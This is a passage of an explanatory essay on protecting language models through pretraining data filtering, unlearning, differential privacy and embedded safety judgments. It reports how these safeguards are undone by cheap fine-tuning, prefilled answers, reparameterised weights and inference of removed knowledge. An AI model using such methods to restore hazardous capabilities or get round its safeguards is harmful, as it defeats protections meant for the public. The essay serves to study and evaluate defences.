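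O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much against a determined attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run costs about $50 in computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data, which may be harder to get than the computing. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble.

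### What a filtered model can still work out

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could do the same, although the person using it could also search without the model.

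Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining, did prevent this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every defence failed when the attack combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. An attempt to teach the models false biology also failed and often raised their scores on the real questions.

A model may also infer what the filter removed. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. Some sentences described what a drug does, and others named the drug that produces a given effect. Only sentences of the second kind about harmful effects counted as unsafe and were removed. A small model's training data still included the statement that drug B leads to heart failure, and the model could learn from the harmless examples how to reverse it and identify a drug that causes heart failure.

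After safety training, this model refused direct requests, but it gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the researchers wrote the first word of its answer, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful effect from the training data brought both figures close to zero. It also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, and would probably make a model unsuitable for hospitals, which need information about side effects.

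### Filtering at different scales

Larger models might fill such gaps more easily, which would make filtering less useful as models grow. The evidence so far suggests the opposite, though the follow-ups cited here used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experiments on pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

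In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, theequivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. These results measure how little the models learned about medicine, not how hard it would be to teach them afterward.

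Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn to predict the missing parts of protein sequences. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights. As model size increased, the filtered models improved 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's ability to model viral proteins for $47 to $79. Most of these sequences are public, so obtaining them is not an obstacle. The cost of fine-tuning rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

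In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing knowledge explains the resistance at all. Two sets of weights can compute identical outputs but learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues converted the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model to an equivalent form that learns faster, then trained it on biology questions for 293 steps.

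| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, converted | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The conversion closed the gap on the training questions, but a model can memorise those answers. On new questions, the conversion closed a little over half of the gap. The comparison also uses the faster form only for the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artifact, but they limit their conclusion to these runs and this training budget. They are right more generally that perfect filtering makes the weights independent of the excluded documents but doesn't set a minimum number of steps for learning the subject later.

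### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning takes much less compute than pretraining a new model because it starts from a finished one. A common method, RMU, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces internal activations close to a random vector, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. Circuit breaking is similar, but it pushes the activations on harmful text to be at right angles to the original ones. In both cases, the later layers no longer receive the information needed to produce a useful answer.

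An example from Rosati and colleagues helps explain why this protection can disappear quickly. Suppose that most of a network turns a question x into a list of useful features φ(x), and the last layer turns those into an answer:

answer = Wφ(x) + b

If someone sets W to zero, the answer is always b and carries no information about the right answer. But the features remain, so further training only has to rebuild W. Rosati and colleagues constructed a case in which one training step is enough. Real unlearning changes the network in messier ways, but it can also leave most of the earlier computation intact, as the wrappers did in the letter-counting models.

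In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took one thirteenth as many tokens as teaching medicine to the model that had never seen medical tokens. It took about two thirds as many tokens as teaching medicine to a model whose training data had whole documents removed.

Developers can also suppress a subject during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a corpus without its most medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The table shows the results for models with about a billion weights.

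| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Undoing suppression took 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone, up from 3 times in the smallest models. Suppression damaged biology performance more than document filtering did, but less than the other two methods. Even so, every method eventually failed, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

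The 0.10 million tokens for filtering and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* come from very different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Glarou and Jaggi's models only had to predict medical text as well as a small unfiltered model, and they could probably make much of that progress by learning its vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues' models had to answer questions about specific facts. Knowing that a safeguard survived a certain amount of training therefore means little without knowing what would have counted as failure.

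*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which confines what the model learns from flagged documents to a reserved set of weights that the developer can then remove. This method worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled, because unflagged documents on the same subject also tended to change the reserved weights.

### Differential privacy for the whole corpus

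None of these methods protects Ben, because his address has nothing to do with biology. To protect him, the developer would have to apply differential privacy to pretraining itself. Google did this with VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start.

VaultGemma's training used the same clipping and noise as the hospital's, but it drew about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens at each of 100,000 steps, compared with the hospital's 100 or so notes per step. The guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If Ben's forum page fits into one sequence and appears once, a 50% suspicion that the page was in the corpus can rise to at most 88%.

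The sequence is an awkward unit of privacy because it matches neither a person nor a document. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. With seven copies, Ben's limit under the group privacy rule would be ε = 14, which rules out almost nothing. Clara's limit would be even weaker if her blog runs to 10,000 words, because it would fill at least 14 sequences and give ε = 28, before adding 1 for the hospital. Her earlier total of 3 assumed that the whole blog counted as one record.

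Two details weaken the guarantee slightly. First, if training used the full 13 trillion tokens in the dataset, there were about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is a little above one divided by the number of sequences, and the usual advice is to keep it well below that. Second, Google built the tokeniser without differential privacy.

Sinha and colleagues tested for memorisation by running the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples. They found no exact or near matches, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had reproduced some text. The test uses only prompting, so it can't prove that nothing is recoverable, but here it supplements a proof.

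Training with differential privacy substantially reduces the model's performance. The table compares VaultGemma with a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, which checked the claims in articles the models wrote on scientific topics.

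| Percentage correct | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. In the last row, however, VaultGemma wrote no more accurately than GPT-2 about topics whose Wikipedia articles appeared after GPT-2's release, even though VaultGemma had probably been trained on those articles.

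### Why repeated facts survive

VaultGemma does know some facts, because contributions that many records share add up, as with the doctors' abbreviations in the hospital's notes. A rough calculation shows the effect of repetition. On average, training used each sequence about four times. If the clipping limit is 1, a fact on a single page can therefore push the weights in its direction by about 4 in total. The noise in that direction had a standard deviation of 0.614 at each step, which accumulates over 100,000 steps to

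0.614 × √100,000 ≈ 194

The noise hides the fact. If the fact is on 1,000 pages that all push the same way, their total is about 4,000, which stands out clearly from the noise.

This is a best case, since it treats every step as equally large and ignores how noise elsewhere disturbs the weights the fact depends on. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* trained GPT-2 on invented facts with differential privacy, and the model learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even with 60 repetitions in each of 15 passes. But those passes had fewer than 600 examples. VaultGemma trained on half a million sequences per step, which gives a shared pattern a much better chance of standing out from the noise, so the threshold probably doesn't carry over.

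Repetition is also a poor guide to what is private. If a thousand websites copied Ben's address, a model could learn it as easily as the capital of France. A fact about a rare disease isn't private, but the model would fail to learn it if it appeared on only a few pages.

The developer might reduce the loss by first training without differential privacy on a small corpus of public text, either curated or used with consent, as Tramèr and colleagues suggest, and then training with differential privacy on the rest of the web. The theorem for two-stage training covers this case, so Ben would get a finite limit, and only people mentioned in the first corpus would have none. In the GPT-2 experiment, a pretrained model learned repeated facts more easily under noise than one that started from random weights, which suggests that earlier training helps. It is unclear whether training on such a small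 corpus would help enough.

### Safety training during pretraining

Filtering works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered and rewritten harmful text in general, and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any specific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

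Li and colleagues therefore add safety judgments to the pretraining corpus. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and insert a safety classifier's short judgment after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. The text ends after an "Unsafe" judgment. A model that learns to predict this text also learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if the judgment is "Unsafe". The later fine-tuning uses the same format. The method addresses shallow alignment directly because it trains the model to stop at any point in a text, not only at the start of an answer.

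They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of such text, and compared it with one that learned the judgments only in fine-tuning. The first recognised 91% of unsafe responses and the second 80%. When the models were trained on harmful examples, the second soon stopped judging its own text, while the first retained this behaviour much better.

This suggests that earlier safety training lasts longer, but the first model had also seen vastly more judgments than the second, so timing may not explain the difference. A fair test of the elasticity theory would give both models the same number of judgments. Glarou and Jaggi did hold the number of suppression steps fixed, and found that starting early didn't make suppression more durable. In models with 521 million weights, undoing suppression that began 60% of the way through pretraining took 16 times as much training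 as undoing filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for suppression from the beginning. Starting early did less damage to the models' ability in biology.

The durability also depended on who ran the training. Li and colleagues assumed a provider that mixes about 30 of its own safety examples into the customer's data and makes the finished model begin each answer with a judgment. With both measures, harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time after training on harmful examples and never after training on maths problems. Without them, the rates were 79.5% and 20.75%, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave both measures out.

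### Knowledge, records and conduct

These methods differ in what they limit, so one can't stand in for another.

| Method | What it limits | Basis | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | What the model learns about a subject | Tests | Training on that subject can restore it |
| Unlearning and circuit breaking | Use of knowledge that the weights may still hold | Tests | A little training often restores it |
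| Private pretraining | Influence of one record | Proof | The limit holds unless training uses the record again |
| Safety reflection | What the model does with a request | Tests | Protection was weak without the provider's controls |

A privately pretrained model can learn virology because thousands of papers cover it, and a model that hasn't learned virology can still recite Ben's address. A model trained to reflect on safety might refuse to explain virology or recite the address, even though its weights contain the information needed to do both.

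Combining the methods would cover more, but filtering is unusually difficult for a hospital. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* flagged words such as "pathogen", which are common in the hospital's notes on infections. The harmless fine-tuning that left the filtered models unchanged used encyclopaedia articles, not medical records. If the hospital trained such a model on its own notes, it might restore some of the knowledge that its supplier had filtered out.
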